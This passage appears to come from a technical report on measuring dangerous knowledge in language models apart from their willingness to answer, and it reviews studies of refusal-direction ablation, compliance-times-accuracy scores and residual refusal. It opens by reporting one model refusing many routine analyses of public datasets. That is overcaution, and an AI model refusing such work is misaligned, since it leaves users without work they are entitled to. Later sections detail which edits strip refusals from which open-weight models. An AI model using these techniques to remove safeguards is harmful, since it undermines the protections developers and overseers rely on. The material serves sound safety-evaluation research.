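The difference between $S$ and $a$ can be just as large in practice. In *DISCERN*, Huang, Tapia-Pacheco and colleagues (2026) tested AI models on life-science data analysis. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 refused many of the tasks, although they were routine analyses of public datasets. On the tasks that tested whether a model could carry out and check an analysis, it attempted only 56.9% but scored 83.8 out of 100 on those, more than any of the eight other models. Multiplying the two figures gives a score of roughly 48, which would put it ahead of only GPT-4.1, a much older model.

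The lower figure estimates how much work a user would get from the model, and the higher one estimates how well it does the work it accepts. Neither measures what it could do on the tasks it refused. Huang and colleagues treat the two figures as separate quantities and leave Fable 5 out of their ranking. Jin and colleagues take a similar precaution. Their score for how harmful a model's answers are covers only the requests the model complied with, so they always report it with the share of requests that produced no compliant answer.

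Huang and colleagues also checked whether Fable 5 had refused the harder tasks. They rated each task's difficulty by how badly the eight other models did on it, from 0 if all of them got full marks to 1 if none scored anything. The average was 0.309 for the 73 tasks Fable 5 did not answer and 0.262 for the 108 it did, a difference that could easily be due to chance. But its refusals depended on the subject. It refused all ten tasks on preparing protein data, which the other models did well on, and none of the four on linking predicted gene expression to disease, which they did badly on. Since a model can be better at some subjects than at others, the refused tasks can't be assumed to be like the rest. Huang and colleagues warn that their result does not show that the scores are missing at random.

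The same warning applies to tests of dangerous knowledge, where models are designed to refuse questions on certain subjects. An evaluator should not assume that a model would do as well on the questions it refused as on those it answered, even if the two groups seem equally hard.

### Matched harmless questions

To estimate the damage from ablation, the evaluator can give the original and ablated models a set of harmless questions that resemble the hazardous ones in subject, format and difficulty. The original model should not refuse these, so any change in accuracy should come from the edit. If accuracy falls from 80% to 76%, the model has lost 4 points out of 80, or 5% of its correct answers. Nikolić and colleagues call the equivalent loss from a jailbreak the "jailbreak tax".

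If ablation also made the model lose 5% of its correct answers on the hazardous questions, the 114 it got right are 95% of what an undamaged model would have got right, which is 114 / 0.95 = 120. Adding 0 to 10 correct answers for the remaining refusals gives a corrected range of 60% to 65%.

The evaluator could instead add back the 4 points, which would raise the conditional accuracy from 60% to 64%, or about 122 correct answers. The two methods give similar results here, but the results differ more when the model does much worse on the hazardous questions than on the harmless ones. If its conditional accuracy were 20%, the first method would raise it to about 21% and the second to 24%.

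A net fall of 4 points may also be due to chance. On a harmless set of 200 questions, it means eight fewer correct answers. If the model now fails eight questions it used to answer correctly and has gained none, ablation has probably done some damage, but if it has lost 20 and gained 12, the fall may only be chance. The loss can be much larger than in this example in models trained to reason at length before they answer. *Where Do Reasoning Models Refuse?* reports that these models typically lose 5–30% of their original score.

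Either correction assumes that ablation does as much damage on hazardous questions as on harmless ones. *Detection Is Cheap, Routing Is Learned* (Frank, 2026) gives a reason to doubt this. After Frank removed a direction associated with topics politically sensitive in China from four models, three gave mostly accurate or partly accurate answers. The fourth, Qwen3-8B, no longer refused but confabulated in 72% of its replies, for example by substituting Pearl Harbor for Tiananmen Square. Removing the same model's direction for refusing harmful requests never made it substitute one event for another. The damage was therefore concentrated on the subject the model had been avoiding, and questions about other history might not have revealed it.

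Weidener, Brkić and colleagues (2026) show in *RefusalBench* how closely evaluators can match questions. Their test has 141 protein-design prompts in 47 sets of three. Within a set, the task stays the same and only the target changes: an ordinary human protein, a protein from a dangerous pathogen, and either a toxin or a protein from an even more tightly controlled organism. They checked that the three groups of prompts, one for each kind of target, did not differ significantly in length and that no technical keyword appeared in only one group. A difference in refusals between the groups is therefore likely to reflect the risk of the target.

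The 19 models refused from under 1% to about 95% of these prompts. Another 16% of all replies addressed the task but left out substantial parts, so the compliance rate depends heavily on whether the evaluator counts these partial replies as attempts. *RefusalBench* measures whether models answer, not whether their answers are correct. To use its design to estimate damage, an evaluator would need answer keys for all three versions of each task. Even then, accuracy may differ between versions because a model knows more about a well-studied human protein than about an obscure toxin.

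Nikolić and colleagues avoided this last problem by changing the wording of questions without changing the answers. They rewrote school arithmetic problems to be about bombs and other alarming things, which made Claude 3.5 Haiku refuse most of them. They also wrote a harmless version of each problem, about unicorns and magic potions, and kept only the problems that the model solved in that version. Any later failure on the alarming version could not be due to a lack of arithmetic. Evaluators can't do the same for most dangerous knowledge, because a fact about a pathogen has no harmless version with the same answer.

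### Random directions

Removing any direction disturbs a model slightly, and that disturbance alone might stop it from refusing. To test for this, the evaluator replaces $\hat r$ with a random vector of length one and ablates that direction instead. If the model still refuses, ordinary ablation must work because of something specific to the refusal direction.

Winninger (2026), in *Fast Multi-dimensional Refusal Subspaces via RFM-AGOP*, removed up to ten random directions from Qwen3 8B and 14B without changing the models' refusal rates. But in the smallest model, Qwen3 1.7B, removing more random directions raised the share of harmful requests it fulfilled from 22% to 45%. Removing the ordinary refusal direction raised that share to 80%, so general disturbance may account for part of the effect in this model.

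Evaluators need a random-direction control for every quantity they measure, because ablating a random direction can affect some quantities more than others. *Can LLMs Reliably Self-Report Adversarial Prefills, and How?* (2026) tested whether models recognise that someone else has written the beginning of their reply. Llama-3.1-8B claimed its own replies more often than replies with a planted beginning, by 27.6 percentage points. Ablating the refusal direction reduced this gap to almost nothing. Ablating a random direction reduced it to 10.9 points on average over ten tries, more than half the reduction from ablating the refusal direction. On Qwen3-14B, a random direction had about as much effect as the refusal direction. A study of knowledge should therefore also report the randomly ablated model's accuracy on the harmless questions.

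A random direction is a rather weak comparison. In a space with thousands of dimensions, it usually captures very little of any activation, whereas the refusal direction captures a large difference between two kinds of request. So Frank also removed directions for sentiment and formality, which carry real information. Among the controls, the largest change in the rate of political refusals across five models was 8.3 percentage points, in a model that went from refusing 3 of 48 prompts to refusing 7. With so few prompts, the evaluator can rule out a large effect of disturbance but not a small one.

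### Repeated runs

Chance affects both the making of the ablated model and the answers it gives. Young ran some of the edits twice to see how much the results varied, then compared the older and newer models in five pairs of releases, using two classes of method. Only one of the ten comparisons showed a change in leftover refusals clearly larger than the variation between runs. An evaluator who makes a single ablated model can't tell whether its score is typical.

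A language model usually picks its words partly at random, so it may answer a question correctly once and wrongly the next time. Weidener and colleagues sent every prompt to every model five times. Five tries per question are enough to estimate an average over many questions, but too few to estimate the success rate on any one question precisely. A model that fails a question all five times could still have a 45% chance of success on each try, at the usual 95% confidence level. *New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* (2026) uses a rule of thumb for larger numbers of tries: if a model fails all $K$ tries, its true success rate could be as high as about $3/K$. After 128 failures, the rate could still be as high as 2.3%, which may matter if a user can make hundreds of attempts and recognise a correct answer.

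### Missing knowledge, or knowledge that the edit did not bring out

When an ablated model answers a question wrongly, the evaluator learns that this edit, with this prompt and this number of tries, did not produce a correct answer. Saying that the model lacks the knowledge is a much stronger claim, because it implies that no other edit, prompt or method would succeed either. *Frontier Lag* (2026) argues that a claim about a model's capabilities is a claim about a test set-up unless it specifies how the testers elicited them.

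Better elicitation can make a very large difference to test scores. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), from Google DeepMind, cites researchers who improved scores on a cybersecurity test by up to 20 times with techniques such as letting models use tools and reason step by step. It also points out that there will always be some further way to improve a model's performance, so evaluators have no obvious point at which to stop. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) concluded that tests were not yet good enough to rule out a given harmful capability.

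Correct answers are stronger evidence of knowledge than wrong answers are of its absence. If the 200 questions in the example are open-ended, so that lucky guesses are rare, the ablated model's 114 correct answers show that refusal was hiding a good deal of knowledge. Better elicitation could reveal more knowledge but would not overturn that finding. The 76 wrong answers may be due to missing knowledge, damage from the edit, a bad prompt or bad luck, so the 40% estimate of missing knowledge is better read as the share of attempted questions on which this method failed.

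## Experiments in which willingness and ability came apart

If ablation changes only willingness, a capable model that refuses a task should start to succeed at it, while a model that attempts the task but lacks the skill should keep failing. Carleo and colleagues could test both predictions at once because they gave the same task to three sizes of one model.

### Adding a flaw to safe code

Carleo and colleagues wanted matched pairs of safe and flawed programs to train software that detects security flaws. Existing collections, built from records of real flaws, have wrong labels in 20% to 71% of cases. The task was to rewrite a safe program to contain a specified flaw, a well-known weakness in code that queries a database.

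The experiment used Alibaba's Qwen2.5-Coder models with 3, 7 and 14 billion parameters. It also used 70 safe programs from two public collections, with 20 long web applications from PromSec and 50 short snippets from SafeCoder. Each model received the same prompt for each program three times before ablation and three times after, which produced 1,260 outputs.

Three automatic detectors searched the outputs for the flaw. An output that no detector flagged counted as a failure. If any of them flagged an output, two of the researchers examined it separately. The two agreed about 90% of the time and settled their disagreements by discussion. At least one detector flagged 473 of the ablated models' 630 outputs, but all three flagged only 71. The published counts imply that the researchers upheld all 473 flags.

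The table gives the percentage of outputs that were refusals and the percentage that contained the flaw.

| Model and programs | Refused, original | Succeeded, original | Refused, ablated | Succeeded, ablated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3B, long | 0.0 | 31.7 | 1.7 | 25.0 |
| 3B, short | 6.7 | 50.0 | 0.0 | 48.0 |
| 7B, long | 73.3 | 21.7 | 0.0 | 90.0 |
| 7B, short | 4.7 | 94.0 | 0.0 | 89.3 |
| 14B, long | 100.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 88.3 |
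| 14B, short | 100.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 96.7 |

Before ablation, the 14B model refused everything and scored zero, so an evaluator who looked only at success rates would have ranked it below the 3B model. After ablation, it succeeded in 88% of cases on the long programs and 97% on the short ones.

The 3B model had almost no refusals to remove, and ablation did not improve its success rate, which fell by 7 points on the long programs and 2 on the short ones. These drops are within the variation between runs. When the researchers read its failed outputs, they found that the model was attempting the task but making two common mistakes. It copied the safe code and only added a comment, or it changed an unrelated part of the program and left the safe step alone.

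The 7B model refused 73% of the prompts with long programs but only 5% of those with short ones, although the instruction to add the flaw was the same. Carleo and colleagues suggest that long programs look more like the harmful examples in safety training, but they did not test this. Someone who had used only the short programs would have concluded that refusal hardly affected the model's score.

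### Using the original model's own answers as a yardstick

The 14B model's results show that refusal had hidden an ability, but they can't show whether ablation also changed that ability, because the original model never attempted the task. The 7B model allows a closer check on the long programs because it refused most, but not all, of those prompts.

Before ablation, the model refused in 44 of its 60 outputs on those programs and attempted the task in the other 16, succeeding in 13. Its compliance rate was therefore 27% and its conditional accuracy was 81%. If ablation only raised the compliance rate to 100%, and the refused and attempted prompts were equally hard, the model should succeed about 81% of the time. The ablated model succeeded in 54 of 60 cases, or 90%.

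This is the study's most direct evidence that the edit reveals existing ability rather than adding it, because the prediction comes from the same model doing the same task before the edit. The success rate should have risen well above 81% if ablation had taught the model the task, and fallen well below 81% if ablation had badly damaged its ability to write code. The 9-point rise is not good evidence of added skill, since a model with a true success rate anywhere between about 57% and 93% could plausibly get 13 out of 16.

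With so few attempts, however, a modest gain or loss would go unnoticed. Carleo and colleagues conclude that ablation turns each refusal into the answer the model would have given if it had complied. Similar overall rates don't establish this for individual programs, since the edited model could succeed on different programs than the original would have.

On the short programs, the 7B model's success rate instead fell after ablation. The original refused 7 of 150 prompts and succeeded in 141 of its 143 attempts, or 99%. The ablated model attempted all 150 and succeeded in 134, or 89%. Chance may account for part of this fall, because the ablated model's success rate varied between runs with a standard deviation of 5.8 points, but the edit may also have slightly damaged the model. Neither set of programs gives much reason to think that ablation improved the model's skill.

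### How far the code results extend

The study covers one type of flaw, one programming language and one family of models. The flaw is also easy to add, since it takes a small change to one step of a program and introductory texts describe it. Planning a long project or solving an unfamiliar problem draws on more of a model's abilities, and ablation might damage the additional ones without affecting short edits.

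Carleo and colleagues also removed several directions from each edited layer, up to eight in the two larger models and two in the smallest, whereas Arditi and colleagues removed only one. Their results therefore don't show that removing one direction would work as well. Removing fewer directions from the 3B model also complicates the comparison between sizes, though a stronger edit could hardly have made that model more willing than it already was. All the models ran with their weights compressed to save memory. This is a more serious complication, because compression may harm a small model more than a large one and the researchers did not repeat the tests without it.

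The gap between the 3B and 14B models also depends on how often the detectors missed a flaw. They flagged nothing in 123 of the ablated 3B model's 210 outputs, compared with 12 of the 14B model's. Carleo and colleagues count all of these as failures, which they consider conservative. But if a similar share of each model's unflagged outputs contained real flaws, far more of the 3B model's successes would have been miscounted as failures, and the true gap would be smaller than the reported one.

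To check that the ablated models could still write code, the researchers mainly tested whether the output was valid Python. At least 93% of it was, for every model and both collections. Valid code can still do the wrong thing, and they did not test whether the rewritten programs kept their other functions. They did read some of the 14B model's outputs and found that it had changed only the necessary step. They also measured how far ablation shifted each model's predictions. The shift was similar for all three sizes, but this adds little because it doesn't show that the shift was small.

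### Hazardous knowledge in larger models

In *The Safety Gap Toolkit*, Dombrowski, Bowen and colleagues (2025) at FAR.AI, an AI safety research organisation, tested models' knowledge of biology, chemistry and hacking, which concerns evaluators of dangerous capabilities. They used two families of open-weight models, Meta's Llama-3 and Alibaba's Qwen-2.5, with between 0.5 billion and 405 billion parameters. They define the safety gap as the difference in dangerous capability between a model with its safeguards and the same model without them.

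They measured knowledge with WMDP. For each question, they took the answer letter to which the model gave the highest probability, out of four, as its choice. The model did not have to write an answer, so it could get a score even if it would have refused.

Measuring compliance required questions that models do refuse. A language model wrote open-ended questions about biological weapons, chemical weapons and cyberattacks, and a safety classifier filtered out the harmless ones. This left 1,111 questions, none with an answer key. A judge decided whether each reply complied. As a check on general quality, another model graded answers to 100 trivia questions.

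The table shows their results for biology and the trivia questions, in percent. Each arrow points from the original model's result to the ablated model's. The last column shows results for models the researchers fine-tuned on 51 harmful requests paired with compliant replies.

| Model | WMDP biology | Compliance, biology | Trivia quality | Trivia quality, fine-tuned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2 1B | 57 → 56 | 2 → 67 | 80 → 81 | 58 |
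| Llama-3.2 3B | 66 → 66 | 3 → 85 | 89 → 87 | 74 |
| Llama-3.1 8B | 73 → 74 | 0 → 98 | 93 → 92 | 70 |
| Llama-3.1 70B | 83 → 82 | 39 → 100 | 96 → 95 | 85 |
| Llama-3.3 70B | 82 → 82 | 18 → 99 | 97 → 98 | 84 |
| Qwen-2.5 1.5B | 67 → 65 | 75 → 92 | 87 → 82 | 69 |
| Qwen-2.5 7B | 75 → 74 | 43 → 99 | 93 → 93 | 88 |
| Qwen-2.5 32B | 81 → 81 | 20 → 100 | 95 → 94 | 88 |
| Qwen-2.5 72B | 84 → 84 | 21 → 98 | 97 → 97 | 89 |

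Ablation moved none of the 27 WMDP scores, which cover these nine models in three subjects, by more than 2 points. This is better evidence that hazardous knowledge survives ablation than results from a school science test, although recognising the right option is easier than producing an answer.

Dombrowski and colleagues summarise compliance as rising from under 5% to as much as 95%. This fits the smaller Llama models and the 405B model reasonably well. But before ablation, the 70B Llama models already complied with 18% and 39% of the biology questions, and the Qwen models complied with between 18% and 78% of questions, depending on size and subject. After ablation, several models complied with nearly every question.

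Fine-tuning left the WMDP scores almost unchanged too, but it lowered the quality of the trivia answers, typically by 10 to 30 points in the Llama models and by 5 to 8 in the three largest Qwen models. Llama-3.1 8B kept its biology score of 73% while its trivia quality fell from 93% to 70%. An evaluator who looked only at multiple-choice scores would have missed this loss. Ablation lowered trivia quality by 2 points or less in most models and by 5 in Qwen-2.5 1.5B.

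Fine-tuning also produced less compliance than ablation in every model in the table. On these results, ablation is the better control, though it isn't always available. The researchers found no suitable direction in the smallest Qwen model and could not make a good ablated version of the 405B Llama.

### Multiplying accuracy by compliance

Dombrowski and colleagues combine knowledge and willingness into one number, "effective dangerous capabilities", by multiplying the WMDP score by the compliance rate. In biology, the ablated Llama-3.1 8B scores 0.74 × 0.98 = 0.73, while the original scores 0 because it complied with practically none of the questions.

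In the score $S = c \times a$, the accuracy $a$ is measured on the questions the model attempted. The product here instead combines compliance on dangerous open-ended questions, whose answers nobody has marked for correctness, with accuracy on multiple-choice questions that are mostly harmless in themselves. It equals the share of dangerous questions that the model answers correctly only if the model's accuracy is the same on both sets and whether it complies with a question is independent of whether it knows the answer.

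Independence can fail badly. Let $k$ be the share of the dangerous questions that a model would get right if it attempted them all. The share it actually answers correctly is

$$S = ck + \operatorname{Cov}(C, K)$$

where $C$ is 1 for a question the model attempts and 0 for one it refuses, and $K$ is 1 if it would answer correctly and 0 if not. The covariance is positive if the model tends to attempt the questions it knows, negative if it tends to refuse them, and zero if the two are independent.

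Suppose a model attempts 50 of 100 dangerous questions and would get 60 right if it attempted them all. Multiplying the two rates gives 30%, but the share it answers correctly can be anywhere from 10% to 50%, depending on which questions it refuses. If all 50 refusals fall on questions it knows, it answers only 10 correctly. If it refuses all 40 questions it doesn't know and 10 that it knows, it answers 50 correctly.

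Without assuming independence, the rate must lie between $c + k - 1$ (or zero, if that is negative) and the smaller of $c$ and $k$. For the original Llama-3.1 70B in biology, with $c$ = 0.39 and $k$ = 0.83, the range is 22% to 39%. For the ablated Llama-3.1 8B, it is only 72% to 74%. The assumption therefore matters most for models that refuse some questions and answer others, and hardly at all once ablation has removed nearly every refusal. It also has some support, since Epifantsev and colleagues found no significant correlation between refusals and correct multiple-choice answers in two small models.

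Both ranges assume that $k$ equals the WMDP score, and ablation doesn't make that assumption safer. Dombrowski and colleagues acknowledge that their score is too high if models are worse at dangerous questions than at WMDP's. Guessing also inflates it. The ablated Llama-3.2 1B scored 36% on WMDP's cybersecurity questions, where blind guessing gets 25%, and complied with 71% of the dangerous questions, which gives a product of 26%. If the model guessed blindly whenever it couldn't answer a WMDP question, it could answer only about 15% of the questions without guessing, and the product would be about 10%.

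*A Toolkit for Estimating the Safety-Gap*, FAR.AI's announcement of the project, describes a closer match between the two sets of questions. The researchers took WMDP chemistry questions that a classifier had flagged as dangerous, rewrote them as open-ended questions and measured how often the model complied. They still multiplied the accuracy rate by the compliance rate. Since WMDP supplies the right answers, an evaluator could instead count the correct open-ended replies, without assuming that accuracy and compliance are independent. Where no answer key exists, reporting the two rates side by side, as Jin and colleagues do with harmfulness and non-compliance, avoids implying that anyone has counted correct dangerous answers.

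The product also makes the safety gap, the difference between the original and ablated models' scores, harder to interpret. Dombrowski and colleagues conclude that the gap widens as models get larger. In biology, the ablated Llama models' scores rise with size, from 0.38 for the 1B model to 0.56 for the 3B, 0.73 for the 8B and 0.81 for Llama-3.3 70B. But the gap falls from 0.73 for the 8B model to 0.66 for Llama-3.3 70B, because the original 70B model refused less. A small gap can mean that a model has little dangerous knowledge or that its safeguards were already weak, so the ablated model's score is a better guide to what an attacker could obtain.

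### More compliance with little more skill

Isaac and Gervais (2026), in *Ablating Safety*, measured skill and unsafe compliance separately. Their Security-AR test has 30 defensive security tasks, such as identifying a weakness and proposing a repair, 20 general tasks, and 10 requests for help with misuse. They ran it on three small Qwen-2.5 models. The table gives scores from 0 to 1, averaged across the models.

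| Condition | Defensive tasks refused | Defensive task score | General task score | Unsafe compliance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.17 | 0.46 | 0.74 | 0.10 |
| Random direction removed | 0.11 | 0.47 | 0.76 | 0.10 |
| Refusal direction removed | 0.11 | 0.50 | 0.75 | 0.47 |
| Four refusal directions removed | 0.09 | 0.51 | 0.72 | 0.10 |
| Fine-tuned on security tasks | 0.00 | 0.87 | 0.83 | 0.13 |

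Removing the refusal direction raised unsafe compliance from 0.10 to 0.47, or from 3 to 14 of the 30 replies to misuse requests. The defensive task score rose only from 0.46 to 0.50. The models' measured skill hardly changed, so using compliance to measure capability would wrongly show a severalfold gain.

The higher rate of unsafe compliance is no evidence that the misuse replies were correct. The scoring rule counts any reply that doesn't refuse and contains language describing a procedure, so confident but useless instructions count as much as correct ones. The task score doesn't show that the misuse replies were wrong either, because it comes from different prompts.

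The task score also had little room to rise, because the original models refused only 17% of the defensive tasks, so its small rise doesn't show that refusal hid no ability. If refusals scored zero, the models averaged about 0.46 / 0.83 = 0.55 on the tasks they attempted, and removing every refusal would have raised the overall score to only about 0.55. The edit reduced refusals to 11%, which predicts a score of 0.89 × 0.55 = 0.49, almost exactly what the models got. This is consistent with a change in willingness alone, but removing a random direction reduced these refusals just as much. Under Isaac and Gervais's own rules, such a match leaves the direction unvalidated. On the misuse requests, the effect was specific to the refusal direction, since removing the random one left unsafe compliance at 0.10.

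Fine-tuning produced the opposite pattern. After training on 240 examples of security work, the models scored 0.87 on the defensive tasks, while unsafe compliance rose only to 0.13. So skill, at least as this test measures it, can rise without much change in willingness to help with misuse. The 0.87 probably overstates the improvement, because answers were scored on whether they mentioned required concepts, and the training examples may have taught the models which ones to mention. Isaac and Gervais also ran automatic tests on four code repairs from each version of the 1.5B model. The original and the version without its refusal direction each passed one, and the fine-tuned version passed two.

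The averages hide differences between models. Removing the refusal direction raised the defensive score from 0.53 to 0.59 in the 1.5B model and from 0.39 to 0.54 in the 3B model. The average therefore implies that the smallest model's score fell by roughly 0.09. In an earlier pilot with 26 prompts, all three models' scores fell by 0.08 to 0.12. Differences of this size seem to depend heavily on the choice of questions. The contrast between compliance and skill was more stable. When the researchers repeated the test on the 1.5B model with three random seeds, unsafe compliance rose from 0 to 0.53 on average, while the defensive score went from 0.46 to 0.47.

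These results can't be compared directly with Carleo and colleagues'. Isaac and Gervais estimated the direction from only 24 prompts and removed it from the activations at a selected layer while the model ran, whereas Carleo and colleagues edited the weights of many layers. More than half of the misuse requests still produced no unsafe reply, and removing four directions left unsafe compliance at its original level. Isaac and Gervais's experiment is therefore a less complete control for testing what models know than the ablated code models.

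### Willing answers that are still false

A model can also stop refusing but still give false answers that it learned in training. Casademunt, Cywiński and colleagues (2026), in *Censored LLMs as a Natural Testbed for Secret Knowledge Elicitation*, tested two Qwen3 models on 90 questions about subjects that Chinese developers train their models to censor. The original models often made false statements on these subjects but occasionally answered correctly, which suggests that they had at least some of the knowledge. A judge first decided whether each reply was a refusal, then compared the other replies with a list of verified facts. The researchers tried several ways of getting truthful answers, including using ablated versions that their makers had lightly fine-tuned to repair damage, but none eliminated false answers.

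Casademunt and colleagues favored questions that the models answered sometimes truthfully and sometimes falsely over questions that the models always refused. They expected ablation to do much better on the refused questions, so their choice put it at a disadvantage. A wrong answer from an ablated model may therefore be a falsehood that training taught it to give, even when it can also produce the truth.

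Frank ran a small, human-marked comparison using open-ended questions about politically sensitive history, pooling replies from GLM-4-9B, DeepSeek-R1-7B and Phi-4-mini. After Frank removed the direction for refusing harmful requests, the number of accurate or partly accurate replies rose from 20 to 25 out of 32. The improvement appears only if partial answers get credit, because partly accurate replies rose from 5 to 11 while fully accurate ones fell from 15 to 14.

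## Refusal that survives the ablation

An ablated model is a good willingness-only control only if it has nearly stopped refusing. Most of the models that Dombrowski and colleagues edited came close to that. Young edited a more recent set in November 2026 and found far more refusal. With a single mean-difference direction removed, these models still refused between 21% and 90% of harmful prompts.

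### Five pairs of models

The developer of one editing tool had reported that removing a refusal direction works well on older models but increasingly fails on the latest ones. To test this, Young assembled five pairs of models, each with an earlier and a later release from the same family. Four pairs, from the Qwen, Gemma, OLMo and Mistral families, contain models with 22 to 32 billion parameters. The fifth contains two small Qwen models.

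Software tried 100 versions of each edit and discarded any that shifted the model's predictions for the first token of a reply to a harmless prompt by more than a fixed cap. From the rest, it kept the version with the fewest refusals on 100 harmful prompts. Young then tested that version on 972 other harmful prompts, 772 from four public collections and 200 from Young's own bank of requests for malicious code. Each model answered each prompt once, with any separate reasoning stage switched off, so the results don't cover refusals that form during reasoning. WildGuard, a language model trained to recognise refusals and harmful content, judged the replies.

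The table gives the percentage of the 972 prompts that each model refused. The last column gives the lowest refusal rate that any of the study's four or five main editing methods achieved on that model.

| Model | Original | One mean-difference direction removed | Lowest of the main methods |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-32B | 76.8 | 47.4 | 3.9 |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 89.9 | 74.3 | 14.0 |
| Gemma-2-27B | 88.3 | 73.8 | 26.6 |
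| Gemma-4-31B | 89.3 | 90.1 | 0.6 |
| OLMo-2-32B | 83.2 | 33.5 | 3.6 |
| Olmo-3.1-32B | 84.1 | 68.3 | 10.8 |
| Mistral-Small-2409 | 55.7 | 32.8 | 3.7 |
| Mistral-Small-3.2 | 73.6 | 28.5 | 4.0 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 72.1 | 20.6 | 4.7 |
| Qwen3.5-4B | 88.5 | 54.6 | 18.0 |

Gemma-4-31B refused as often after the mean-difference edit as before it. The cap on the shift in predictions does not alone explain the failure, because the software found no version that brought refusals below 98 of its 100 prompts until the shift reached thirty times the cap. After a different kind of edit, the same model refused only 0.6% of the test prompts. An evaluator who had tried only the mean-difference edit could easily have concluded that Gemma-4-31B resists ablation in general.

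These figures are much higher than the 1% that Arditi and colleagues reported for Llama-3 8B, but the two studies used different models, edits, prompts and ways of counting refusals. Young's edit has to stay under the cap, and it leaves alone some of the weight matrices that Arditi and colleagues changed.

In the earlier worked example, the ablated model's possible scores spanned only 5 percentage points because of leftover refusals. With the rates in this table, the range would be 21 points at best and 90 at worst, and at 90 the evaluator would learn almost nothing from the edit.

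### Older and newer models

Newer models were not always harder to edit. Averaged over the methods that remove directions, the newer OLMo model kept 36.9 points more refusal than its predecessor. The newer Mistral model kept 1.2 points less than its predecessor, even though it had refused 17.9 points more before any edit.

Chance accounts for some of these differences. Young repeated all ten edits of the two small Qwen models with a different random seed, which changes the versions that the software tries. Between runs, the share of refused prompts changed by a median of 9.4 percentage points and by as much as 25.2. With one method, the newer small model kept 14.2 points more refusal than the older one in the first run but no more in the second.

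Young edited the larger models only once per method and so had to assume that their results vary between runs as much as those of the small models. On that assumption, a difference between an older and a newer model has to exceed about 26 points to stand out from this variation, and 5 of the 16 comparisons in the four larger pairs did. If the variation instead shrinks as refusal approaches 0% or 100%, only one comparison, in the OLMo pair, stands out. Young could not tell from the ten repeated edits which assumption is better.

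The choice of prompts also mattered. The newer Gemma model kept 49.3 points more refusal than the older one on the malicious-code requests, but 6.8 points less on the public collections. An evaluator interested in biology should count leftover refusals on biology questions, because a low rate on a general collection of harmful prompts does not guarantee a low rate on those questions.

### Other edits of the same models

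Young also tested eight edited models that other people had published, covering five of the same originals. Four of them refused less than Young's best edit of the same original. One public version of Qwen3.8-27B refused 1.4% of the prompts, against 14.0% for Young's best, and one of Olmo-3.1-32B refused 0.7%, against 10.8%. These versions shifted the models' predictions further, though their average scores on ordinary tests stayed within a point of the originals'. Residual refusal therefore depends on the editing procedure as well as the model, and someone with more time or a looser cap may get a lower rate.

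Published claims about edited models can also be too favourable. The makers of another public version of Qwen3.8-27B reported no refusals on 100 prompts, but the model refused 26.4% of Young's 972 prompts.

Some of the stronger editing methods still remove one direction but adjust the removal to do less damage, and others remove several directions. A third family uses no direction and instead adjusts the weights until harmful requests produce internal activations like those of harmless requests, while keeping the activations for harmless requests steady. Which family left less refusal depended on the model. All of them work from prompts alone, so like plain ablation they don't teach the model answers to dangerous questions. But an edit that changes more of the model has more opportunity to damage what it knows, so an evaluator who picks an edit only for its low refusal rate may get a worse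 control.

### Why one direction may not be enough

Suppose a model refuses weapons requests when their activations extend along one direction, and hateful requests when their activations extend along another at right angles to it. If we represent activations with two numbers instead of thousands, a typical weapons request might be (4, 0), a typical hateful request (0, 4) and the harmless average (0, 0). If the harmful set contains equal numbers of both kinds, its average is (2, 2), so the mean-difference direction points halfway between the two refusal directions. Ablating it turns (4, 0) into (2, −2). Half of the component that triggered the refusal remains, which may be enough to make the model refuse again.

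More generally, let $\hat r$ be the direction that the evaluator removes and $\hat s$ another direction that causes refusal, both of length one. Their cosine similarity, $c = \hat r^{\top}\hat s$, is 1 if they point the same way and 0 if they are at right angles. If an activation $x$ lies entirely along $\hat s$, ablating $\hat r$ leaves

$$\hat s^{\top}x' = (1 - c^2)\,\hat s^{\top}x$$

of the component along $\hat s$. With a similarity of 0.5, three quarters of it survives.

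The directions for different kinds of refusal are often about that far apart. *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* compared 11 kinds in three models with 7 to 9 billion parameters. Some were refusals on grounds of safety or policy, such as refusals to produce hate speech or help with crimes. Others were responses to requests that were incomplete, called for abilities the model lacks, or treated it as a person. The researchers computed a mean-difference direction for each kind from 32 prompts that call for a refusal and 32 harmless ones. In Gemma-2-9B, the similarity between two directions was typically between 0.4 and 0.6. It was 0.92 for hate speech and crime, but only 0.13 for general safety refusals and incomplete requests. Sampling error is unlikely to explain these differences, because directions computed from different samples of the same kind of request had similarities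 of about 0.96 or more.

When the researchers removed a safety direction from Gemma-2-9B, it stopped refusing requests for hate speech and help with crimes altogether. It still declined between 34% and 45% of the requests that were incomplete, unanswerable, beyond its abilities or addressed to it as if it were a person. An evaluator testing for dangerous knowledge could therefore mistake a refusal for ignorance. If an ablated model declines a laboratory question by saying that it is only a text-based AI, it may be refusing in a way that the ablation did not remove.

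How much refusal a direction removed also depended heavily on the prompts used to compute it. No direction computed from a single kind of prompt removed more than 14% of Gemma-2-9B's refusals on a pool of refused prompts of all 11 kinds. Directions computed from a mixture of all 11 removed 46% on average over five random samples, and 74% in the best case. Two directions, each computed from 32 harmful and 32 harmless prompts in the same public collection but chosen by different rules, removed 2% and 76%. Some residual refusal may therefore reflect a poor estimate of the direction, even in a model where a single direction could remove most refusals.

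Wollschläger and colleagues (2025) went further than comparing averages, according to Young. They used optimisation to search for directions whose removal stopped refusals and whose addition caused them, while other behaviour stayed the same. They found sets of such directions that form "concept cones". A cone contains every direction made by mixing a few basic ones in positive amounts, much as every bearing between north and east is a mixture of the two. If refusal occupies a cone, deleting one direction inside it can leave others that still cause refusals. The team also found that two directions at right angles are not necessarily independent, because removing one may change the effect of the other.

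A different explanation is that the model represents the harmfulness of a request separately from the decision to refuse it, as *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately* found in 2025. That study located harmfulness at the end of the user's instruction and refusal at the tokens that follow it. Ifebi, Kong and Mehrotra (2026), in *Minionese*, found further evidence that a model can represent a request as harmful without refusing it. They trained simple detectors on the activations of three models and gave the models the same requests in 18 languages. In some languages the models often complied with harmful requests, although the detectors could still distinguish these from harmless ones. An edit that removes only the decision to refuse might also leave the model's representation of harm in place. The model could then comply but add warnings, leave out steps or steer towards a safer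 version of the request.

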